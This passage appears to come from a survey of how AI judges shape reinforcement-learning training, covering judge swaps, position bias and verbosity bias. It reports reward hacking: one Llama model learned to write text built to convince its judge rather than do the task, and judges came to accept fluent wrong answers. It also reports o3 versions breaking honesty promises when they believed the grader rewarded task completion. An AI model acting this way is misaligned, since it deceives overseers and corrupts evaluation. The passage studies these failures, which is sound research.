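Several of the researchers' predictions were wrong. They expected Llama to refuse at most 25% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve training answers at the 35% cut, but Llama refused 31%. They also expected each further rejection to increase the loss, but for Qwen the loss levelled off after eight rejections.

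Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, both harmless and harmful, with refusal as an option. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so there was no pattern for a trained model to learn, and Yue and Vance did not train any models on that task.

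## Changing the judge while the criteria stay fixed

Two judges can score the same answer differently even when they use the same rubric. To measure directly how this affects the trained model, researchers train several copies of one model with the same prompts, rubrics and settings, but a different judge for each copy. These experiments don't isolate the effect of one bias, because the judges differ in strictness, knowledge and preferred answer length all at once.

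### Five judges, one set of rubrics

*Judging the Judges* compares GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b as training judges. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model with no training as an assistant, and used the medical and scientific prompts and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge gave every answer one overall rating based on the whole rubric. They trained the model for 100 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty.

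The untrained model scored 0.257 out of 1 on HealthBench's English prompts. The trained models' scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, so training with GPT-4o-mini produced about twice the improvement of training with Gemini. Qwen3-4B, the developer's own fine-tuned version of the same model, scored within that range, at 0.308.

The model trained on DeepSeek's judgments scored higher than the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's for communication and asking for missing context, but lower for expressing uncertainty. On prompts describing clear medical emergencies, all five trained models scored below the untrained one, so no choice among these judges would have fixed that problem.

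Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, are weak evidence that the judge matters. The test is scored with an answer key, not by a judge. Averaged over five training runs per judge, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. Models trained with DeepSeek as the judge scored lowest, though they had nearly tied for first in medicine. However, the models' choices depended on the order of the answer options. When the researchers tested one trained model per judge under ten different orders, the range shrank to 36.1–38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%.

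### A second evaluator and a length limit

Because GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench evaluator, the researchers checked for favouritism by having GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the same answers. They also ran a smaller test on 1,000 prompts, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens instead of the main test's 8,192.

| Training judge | Main score | Regraded by GLM | Score with short limit | Average characters, short limit | Answers at the short limit |
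|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.296 | 3,869 | 43% |

The gap between the best and worst of the four regraded models stayed about the same, but the top models were no longer tied. Under the new evaluator, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lost 3.1 points and the one trained with DeepSeek lost 0.7. Another model, trained with GPT-4o as the judge, lost 5.1.

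An evaluator can reverse a ranking without any training. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) covers 23 pairs of systems where human votes determined a winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each recovered the human preference on 22 pairs after 25 verdicts. At every sample size tested, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover it on 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16.

The length limit had a larger effect than the evaluator. In the short test, which had a 1,024-token limit, the model trained by gpt-oss-120b reached the limit on 97% of prompts and scored well below the untrained model. In the main test, which had a longer limit, it came third of five. Gemini's model wrote the shortest answers of the four in the short test and came second there, but it was last of those four in the main test. The two tests used different prompts, but the untrained model scored about the same on both.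 Training also used the 1,024-token limit, so gpt-oss-120b was probably rewarding many unfinished answers.

Two changes to training kept answers short. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the short-limit score from 0.296 to 0.314. Training with LoRA cut the average to 1,629 with almost no change in score.

LoRA also removed the difference between judges. The models trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek as judges both scored 0.295, compared with 0.296 and 0.317 respectively under full training. The researchers suggest that LoRA's small set of added weights had too little capacity to benefit from a better reward. That can't be a general rule, because Yue and Vance also used LoRA and found that some judges made a model refuse whole categories of question, a kind of difference that an average score can hide.

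### Averaging judges and discarding disagreements

One remedy for a judge's quirks is to average its ratings with another judge's. In *Judging the Judges*, a model trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307, between the scores of the models trained on each judge's ratings alone (0.296 and 0.338).

Averaging two judges' scores can do harm because the gap between them varies from answer to answer. GRPO would cancel a constant gap, such as one judge scoring every answer a point higher. One prompt asked whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother may be overridden, and the rubric required the answer to state that it should not be. An answer arguing the opposite received 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from a newer DeepSeek model. Their average is about 3.5, a fairly high score for an answer that fails an essential criterion.

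Averaging across judges also doesn't remove the errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different providers, and estimates that six such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Shared errors caused a majority vote of small judges to fail in Yue and Vance's experiments.

The researchers behind *Judging the Judges* therefore tried two other ways of combining judges. The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. If judge $j$ spreads its probability over the ratings 1 to 5 with mean $E_j$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}_j$, the reward for two judges is

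$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}_j}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 5 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and half the weight of the first. The combined rating, before the division by 5, is therefore 4.33 instead of the unweighted average of 4.

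The second method discards answers on which the judges disagree strongly. When two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale (30% in medicine, or 1.2 points on a 1-to-5 scale), the researchers replace that answer's reward with the average of the remaining answers in its group. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

Discarding raised the Gemini and DeepSeek average from 0.307 to 0.347. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting alone gave 0.330, and combining it with discarding gave 0.364, the best result in the study. The combination scored 0.412 on GPQA, which was not significantly better than the best single judge.

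Other results in the paper make the benefit of discarding less certain. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disagreements, the score rose just 0.3 points. Under the GLM evaluator, the Gemini and DeepSeek average with discarding fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek alone, although the best combination still scored highest, at 0.355. The researchers also acknowledge that if one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses, their disagreement can remove the example from training.

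The results of the search for the best threshold are also hard to explain. On the 1,000-prompt test, the Gemini and DeepSeek average scored 0.314 with no answers discarded, 0.273 with 2% discarded, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Discarding 2% thus lowered the score by about four points, while discarding 5% raised it by nearly two. A likelier explanation than the threshold is that training runs differ by several points for unrelated reasons. If so, luck could also account for part of the 4.3-point spread between the five judges, because the error margins for HealthBench cover the choice of test prompts but not the training seed.

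### Repeated runs on problems with known answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using different judges and two to four seeds per combination. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty. Each judge received the problem and the model's solution, but not the right answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct.

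No judge clearly improved either model. The 0.5B model solved 33% of held-out problems before training and between 2% and 33% after 150 steps, depending on which of seven judges was used in training. The 1.5B model started at 61% and ended between 43% and 61% across five judges. Rewarding answers that were actually correct raised the larger model's score by about 5 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the lack of improvement can be attributed to the judges only for the larger model.

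The judges' acceptance rates did not reveal the damage. A Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 68% of the smaller model's held-out answers at the start and nearly all of them at the end, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 9%. A typical accepted answer was a fluent solution with a mistake in it, such as correct steps followed by a wrong final sum.

The differences between judges here are too large to be due to chance. Wang measured when a judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen at least halfway from its starting value to 100%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge and the 0.5B model, this happened between steps 15 and 23 in all four runs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it happened in one of four runs, at step 119.

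Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations). A judge's size predicted this less well. Judges from three families, all with 7–8 billion parameters, ended up 37%, 67% and 85% of the way to accepting every wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar pattern from another experiment, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

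### Three judges, three similar models

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found much smaller differences. They started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and trained it with three judges in turn, keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings the same. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also evaluated the results. PLawBench tests legal reasoning.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
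|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The three models are within two points of each other on every test, which the researchers take as a sign that applying rubrics reliably matters more in a judge than general capability. But training also improved these models less than it improved the ones in *Judging the Judges*. On the hard prompts, training with the best judge added 3.3 points and training with the worst added 1.8, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was about 2 for the five judges on HealthBench and 1.4 on PLawBench. The two studies' results therefore differ partly because training improved their models by different amounts, though these ratios are rough without repeated runs.

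The starting model may explain the smaller gains, because a 32-billion-parameter assistant has less to learn from a rubric than a 4-billion-parameter model that has never been trained to answer questions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also used one-fifth the learning rate and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), both of which limit how much models trained with different judges can diverge.

Their rubrics may matter too, because each criterion is meant to include the facts a judge needs. One example criterion requires the answer to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding. A vaguer criterion would ask for a scientifically accurate explanation and leave the judge to decide what that is. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more often on the precise criteria (an average κ of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on the vague ones (0.61). This evidence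 covers only the judges' verdicts, and the sample included just 59 vague criteria.

The judges disagreed over the bone marrow answer even though the criterion was explicit. They had to combine a list of criteria into one rating, so each could weigh a violation differently. In QUBRIC, the judge makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each criterion, and fixed weights combine those decisions into a score.

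The judges' verdicts still differed. On 100 decisions checked by people, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 1, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. These opposite errors had little visible effect on the trained models, probably because GRPO cancelled much of the difference in strictness.

Bias in the evaluation is a less likely explanation. If Sonnet favoured the model it had trained, that model should have come first, but it came last or tied for last on every test. However, Sonnet rewarded longer answers during training, and more of its model's answers hit the length limit, which may have hidden an advantage.

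A second judge swap helps separate these explanations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same medical and scientific training data as the five-judge study, but its judges checked each criterion separately and its starting models were already fine-tuned. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with gpt-oss-20b changed Qwen3-1.7B's scores by less than one point on all four tests, while the older Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 1.2 to 3.2 points. Since the rubrics came from the same source, their wording alone probably doesn't account for the spread between the five judges. Separate checks and a fine-tuned starting model are more likely explanations, but no experiment has changed just one of them while swapping judges.

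### Changing how the same judge gives its verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues also kept the judge and the criteria fixed and changed the form of the verdict. They compared the verdicts with the combined judgments of three stronger models to measure their quality, and used gpt-oss-120b to evaluate the quality of the trained models. The two measures often gave conflicting results.

One experiment compared having the judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each criterion from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but training on them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The two accuracy measures aren't quite the same, because the one for ratings gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers attribute the better training results to ratings producing fewer ties, and so fewer groups that give GRPO no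 training signal.

Ties can't be the whole explanation. When gpt-oss-20b gave only a verdict on the medical answers of Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of groups had identical rewards, compared with 6% when the judge wrote a critique first. The trained models still scored within 0.2 points of each other on both medical tests.

Asking the judge for its verdict before its critique gave the highest average score in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker judge. When the critique comes first, a mistake in it can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

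Checking all the criteria in one call takes fewer calls than checking them one at a time, but it lowered the judges' accuracy in seven of eight settings. The trained model scored higher with the single-call method in 6 of 16 comparisons. In the worst case for ties, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 3% to 34%, and the trained model lost about two points. Most effects of these changes on trained models were similarly small. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage of separate checks disappeared.

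### Judges with similar agreement and very different results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences when they compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to train them to predict its scores.

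On a fixed set of answers, judges with and without reasoning looked about equally good. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. The researchers then used the judges to train three models with 4–8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

All the models learned to earn nearly the maximum score from their own judge. Models trained without a reasoning judge improved at first by the reference judge's standard, then got much worse. A larger judge only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, but the models trained with it still improved at first and then got much worse.

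The reference judge's scores for models trained with the reasoning judges kept rising, with a sharp increase after about 700–1,000 steps. When the researchers read answers from the highest-scoring Llama model, they found that it had learned to write text designed to convince a judge that the answer deserved a high score, instead of doing the task. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected did this.

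The approach also worked on an evaluator that was not used in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it. Independent evaluators are therefore necessary but not always enough, so someone also has to read the answers.

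An agreement score can't predict such outcomes because it describes the judge's behaviour on answers that existed before training, while reinforcement learning searches for new answers that the judge overrates. For example, one 8-billion-parameter judge learned to reason without imitating the reference judge. Its agreement was 86.0, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's, but models trained with it declined like those trained with non-reasoning judges. The imitation stage seems to have passed on the reference judge's way of evaluating unfamiliar answers, including the weaknesses that the Llama model later exploited.

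### Models that follow their beliefs about the grader

In all these experiments, a judge influences the model through its verdicts. A model could also learn a more general strategy of predicting what its grader will reward and doing that. Its behaviour would then depend on its predictions about the grader, and could change even if the verdicts stayed the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models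 could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

For a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, late versions also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more than early ones did. Their choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

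The documents described a grader that scores tasks, not a judge applying a constitution, so the result may not carry over fully to AI feedback. It does suggest that changing the judge could affect a model that learns about the change, even before the new judge has scored any answers. Training a model to cheat its grader made it more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, Højmark and colleagues found that these beliefs shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before such training and 86 points after it.

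## Position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour an answer because of where that answer appears in the prompt. Researchers can measure this bias separately from the judge's other flaws by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If it picks the same position both times, order has probably affected its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described the problem in early judges, most of which favoured the first answer.

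### Bias and plain inconsistency

A judge that samples its verdicts can change them even when the prompt stays the same, so a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped doesn't prove position bias. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, whatever their order. Two runs will then disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. If the second run swaps the answers, the judge will pick the first position both times in half of these disagreements and the second position both times in the other half.

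Lee and colleagues had their largest judge compare each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order the second time. The judge picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs. In 94% of those cases it picked the first position, so chance can't explain the result.

Repeating the same prompt is another way to separate the two problems. Shi, Ma and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of position bias, also called *Judging the Judges* but unrelated to the five-judge training study. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its most common verdict 97% of the time on average when they repeated a prompt, but it chose the same winner in only 62% of pairs when they swapped the answers.

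### Measurements across judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench conversations in both orders. They measured how far each judge's choice of position was from an even split. These are nine of the results:

| Judge | Distance from an even split, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
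| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge in the study, yet it also agreed with itself the most on repeated runs, scoring 0.992 out of 1. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so those judges may behave differently when they reason first.

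A judge can have a position bias score near zero and still be very inconsistent, because favouring the first answer on some questions and the second on others cancels out in the average. GPT-4o-mini was only 4.7 points from an even split, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, its verdict changed on 38% of pairs. The median judge's rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench.

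A judge with little position bias on one task may have a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favoured the second of two summaries. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 908 pairs when the order was swapped. It picked the second position both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose a winner in every pair. The share of pairs in which they picked the same position twice ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

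Position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found this pattern across 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They also found that prompt length had little effect. Part of the pattern comes from how they measured the quality gap. They estimated it from the judge's own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so a judge that is often inconsistent makes the gap look small. A simple model of the judge still gives good reason to expect the pattern.

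### Random order weakens the signal

Let Δ be the quality gap between two answers in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures gaps between scores. Let c be the judge's preference for the first position on the same scale. The better answer wins with probability σ(Δ + c) if it comes first and σ(Δ − c) if it comes second. Adding an order term to Bradley–Terry in this way is an old idea, which *DIAL* (2026) traces back to statistical work from 1977. If developers randomize the order, the better answer wins with probability

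$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\Delta + c) + \sigma(\Delta - c)\big]$$

For Δ = 0.5 and c = 2, the two probabilities are 92% and 18%, and their average is 55%. An unbiased judge would pick the better answer 62% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values:

| Order effect c | Better answer wins, Δ = 0.5 | Better answer wins, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 88% |
| 1 | 60% | 84% |
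| 2 | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | 52% | 63% |

The better answer still wins more than half the time, so position bias weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it. A preference model scores each answer separately, without its position as an input, so it learns a smaller gap between the answers' scores and can't learn to reward first place. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a gap of 0.21 instead of 0.5, which limits the trained model about as much as multiplying the KL weight β by 2.3. Collecting more verdicts makes the estimate of 0.21 more precise but doesn't bring it back to 0.5.

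All this assumes that developers use the judge's probabilities, or sample verdicts from them. A judge that always reports its more likely choice will pick whichever answer comes first whenever Δ is smaller than c. Across the two orders, each answer then wins once, so the pair doesn't show which is better. The bias appears mostly in close pairs because a large enough quality gap outweighs the order effect.

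An order effect of 2 is large but realistic. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), judges were asked which of two mathematical proofs was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%. Solving the two equations for each judge gives c ≈ 0.45 for Opus and c ≈ 2.6 for DeepSeek-Prover. These estimates are rough because they treat all pairs as equally difficult.

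### When order follows the source

Position bias becomes a systematic error if an answer's position is correlated with its source. Suppose a developer compares answers from an older and a newer model and always puts the older model's answer first. The newer model's answers are better by Δ = 0.5, and the judge favours the first position by c = 2. The newer answer then wins with probability σ(0.5 − 2), or 18%. A preference model trained on these comparisons scores the newer style 1.5 lower than the older one, although it is better by 0.5.

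Now suppose a third model, which starts out writing in each style half the time, trains on this reward with β = 0.5. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives these results:

| How the judge sees the answers | Newer answer wins | Learned gap | Newer style after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 62% | +0.5 | 73% |
| Bias, random order | 55% | +0.21 | 61% |
| Bias, older answer always first | 18% | −1.5 | 5% |

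The fixed order moves the verdicts by 44 points and the trained model by 68, a transmission of about 1.5. The example assumes that the preference model can distinguish the two styles by their text, since otherwise it could not link the judge's errors to a style.

Even a partly fixed order can cause this. With these numbers, the preference model learns the wrong direction once the older answer comes first in more than 57% of pairs. A data pipeline can easily produce such an imbalance, for example by listing answers in the order the developer collected them. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, listed the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have got a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomized the order before using the benchmark.

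### Judging both orders

Lee and colleagues ran their judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the answers for the second run, and averaged the two probability distributions. If the judge gives the better answer a probability of 92% in one order and 18% in the other, the label is 55%. This equals the long-run average under random order, so averaging doesn't restore the weakened signal either. But it does remove the random variation caused by which answer came first in each pair, as well as any link between position and source.

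The two smaller judges were more biased than the large one. The small judge picked the same position twice in 21% of pairs and the extra-small one in 56%. Unlike the large judge, both favoured the second position in more than 90% of these cases.

After the correction for length, the summarizer trained on the extra-small judge's averaged labels did as well against the baseline as the one trained with the large judge. So a judge with a strong position bias can still produce a useful trained model when developers average both orders. But Lee and colleagues didn't train a model without swapping the order, so we can't tell how much the averaging helped.

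Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. This is cheap for a fixed set of comparisons. Lee and colleagues estimated that both orders together cost $0.06 per pair at GPT-4's prices at the time, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The expense is greater when the judge has to compare answers during training, because comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 calls (*Think Before You Score*, 2026). A group of 16 takes 120 calls in one order or 240 in both, while scoring each answer alone takes 16.

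Some developers instead discard pairs for which the judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped. In the example with Δ = 0.5 and c = 2, the judge favours whichever answer comes first, so discarding loses the pair, while averaging keeps a weak label in the right direction. Discarding removes mostly close pairs, so the preference model sees few examples of small differences in quality. It would also have removed more than half of the extra-small judge's labels in Lee and colleagues' study. However, an averaged label near 50% trains the preference model to treat two answers as about equally good, which is misleading if the judge was too biased to tell them apart.

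Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the weakening. In the example, the log-odds for the better answer are 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, which average to 0.5, the true gap. The result is exact only if the order effect is the same size in both directions, and the method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

Developers can also try to reduce the bias by training the judge. The pairwise reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) initially favoured the second answer, but its choices moved close to an even split during its own reinforcement learning.

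### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that sees only one answer can't be biased by answer order, but other parts of the prompt still have an order, including the criteria and the list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges scoring single answers favour certain score options because of their place in the rubric. Its remedy, similar to Lee and colleagues', is to show the options in several balanced orders and average the results. A fixed preference for one score option matters less under GRPO if it raises every answer's score equally, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the increase.

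Single scores can also be too coarse to separate close answers, which is the main reason to prefer comparisons. Even so, with Lee and colleagues' extra-small judge, training on direct scores produced a better summarizer than training on averaged comparisons. In addition to the preference model going stale, the judge's position bias may have contributed to this difference by making the comparison labels less reliable, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

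### Models trained with and without the correction

No published experiment appears to have trained two language models that differ only in whether the developers corrected for answer order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when the order of the answers changed. It describes randomizing the order when collecting rewards for training, but gives no results for a model trained with a fixed order.

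The closest evidence comes from image generators. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. They used the same judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) in every run and changed only how they asked it to compare the eight images in a group. They measured how often HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences, scored the trained generator's image above the original generator's. The results are averages over 16 seeds at 200 steps and 8 seeds at 600 steps.

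| How the judge compares the images | Calls per group | Wins after 200 steps | Wins after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once, one order | 1 | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| All eight at once, eight orders averaged | 8 | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| In pairs, one order | 28 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| In pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| In pairs, both orders, adding log-odds | 56 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

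When the judge saw all eight images at once, averaging its rewards over different image orders raised the win rate by 7 points after 200 steps. Order had a large effect on those rewards. On a separate set of groups, shuffling the images changed the judge's top choice 62.5% of the time. Some of the gain could come from averaging out other noise, since the judge gave eight verdicts instead of one.

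The image shown first won 62.5% of pairwise comparisons. The one-order method always showed the earlier-sampled image first, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. This only added noise to the reward and didn't teach the generator a particular style, because an image's place in the group has nothing to do with its content.

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and counting votes gained only 0.6 points at 200 steps, which is negligible when results vary by about 5 points between seeds. Summing the log-odds from the two orders instead gained another 3.2 points, probably because voting turns every inconsistent pair into a tie. On a set of good images that were hard to separate, this judge's votes tied in 45% of pairs, while the summed log-odds could still rank them.

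Human raters saw smaller differences. They preferred images from the generator trained with summed log-odds over those from the one-order version 54.6% of the time, and over those from the version trained on votes 53.1% of the time. The second figure is not clearly different from an even split.

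## Preference for long and formatted answers

A judge has verbosity bias if it tends to favour the longer of two equally good answers. Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers, but verbosity bias is harder to measure because they can rarely lengthen an answer without also changing what it says.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to build pairs of answers that differ only in length. One short answer reads: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version adds padding, such as "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles, but it also specifies at least 30 minutes a day of exercise like jogging or cycling and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A judge that picks the longer version could be rewarding the padding or the extra detail.

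Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge shouldn't ignore length altogether. Researchers therefore often measure length bias by comparing the judge's choices with people's. If people pick the longer answer in 40% of pairs and the judge picks it in 60%, the extra 20 percentage points are evidence of bias. This standard is imperfect because people can favour padding too.

### Judges compared with people

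*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of length preference in AI feedback. The researchers first asked GPT-4 to compare texts that one small model had written for three creative prompts. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer text, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer texts may have been better, so the researchers then used conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but agreed much less often when they had chosen the shorter one.

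Their measure of bias is the difference between two error rates:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

The score was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. An unbiased judge can also score above zero. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the person and the judge each identify the better answer 80% of the time, independently. The judge then disagrees with the person 36% of the time when the person chose the shorter answer and 29% of the time when the person chose the longer one, a difference of about 0.08. GPT-4's score is much higher, so human error probably explains only part of it.

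Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar gap in four reward models, which chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of human raters chose it in 33.7%. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 89 pairs, and the reported agreement score implies that all three raters agreed on only about 14 of them. The reward models chose versions with lists or other structure 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so this was hardly a bias by the human standard.

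Formatting can outweigh content in a judge's preference. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of formatting at a time from existing answers and asked judges to compare the versions with and without it. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. After the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one.

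All these results concern verdicts, and the judges are several generations old, so the gaps may be different for current judges.

### Why a preference for length spreads

A model can lengthen its answer to almost any prompt, and adding a paragraph or a list is easier than improving the reasoning. A judge's preference for length also pushes the model in the same direction each time. This explanation fits Yue and Vance's finding that the form of rewarded answers carried over to new questions even when their content did not.

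The exponential formula for a feature bonus can be extended to length. Suppose the judge's score rises by $k$ for each extra token and length is unrelated to quality. If the starting model's answers to a prompt have lengths that follow a bell curve with variance $V$, the best trained model's average length is

$$L_{\text{trained}} = L_{\text{start}} + \frac{kV}{\beta}$$

If the judge picks an answer that is 100 tokens longer 60% of the time, $k$ is about 0.0041. Say the starting model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, so $V$ is 3,600. At β = 1, the average rises by 15 tokens, but at β = 0.1 it rises by 146, to 346. The formula also predicts that answers to open-ended prompts will lengthen most, because their lengths vary most.

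In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a length-biased reward doubled the average length of its answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

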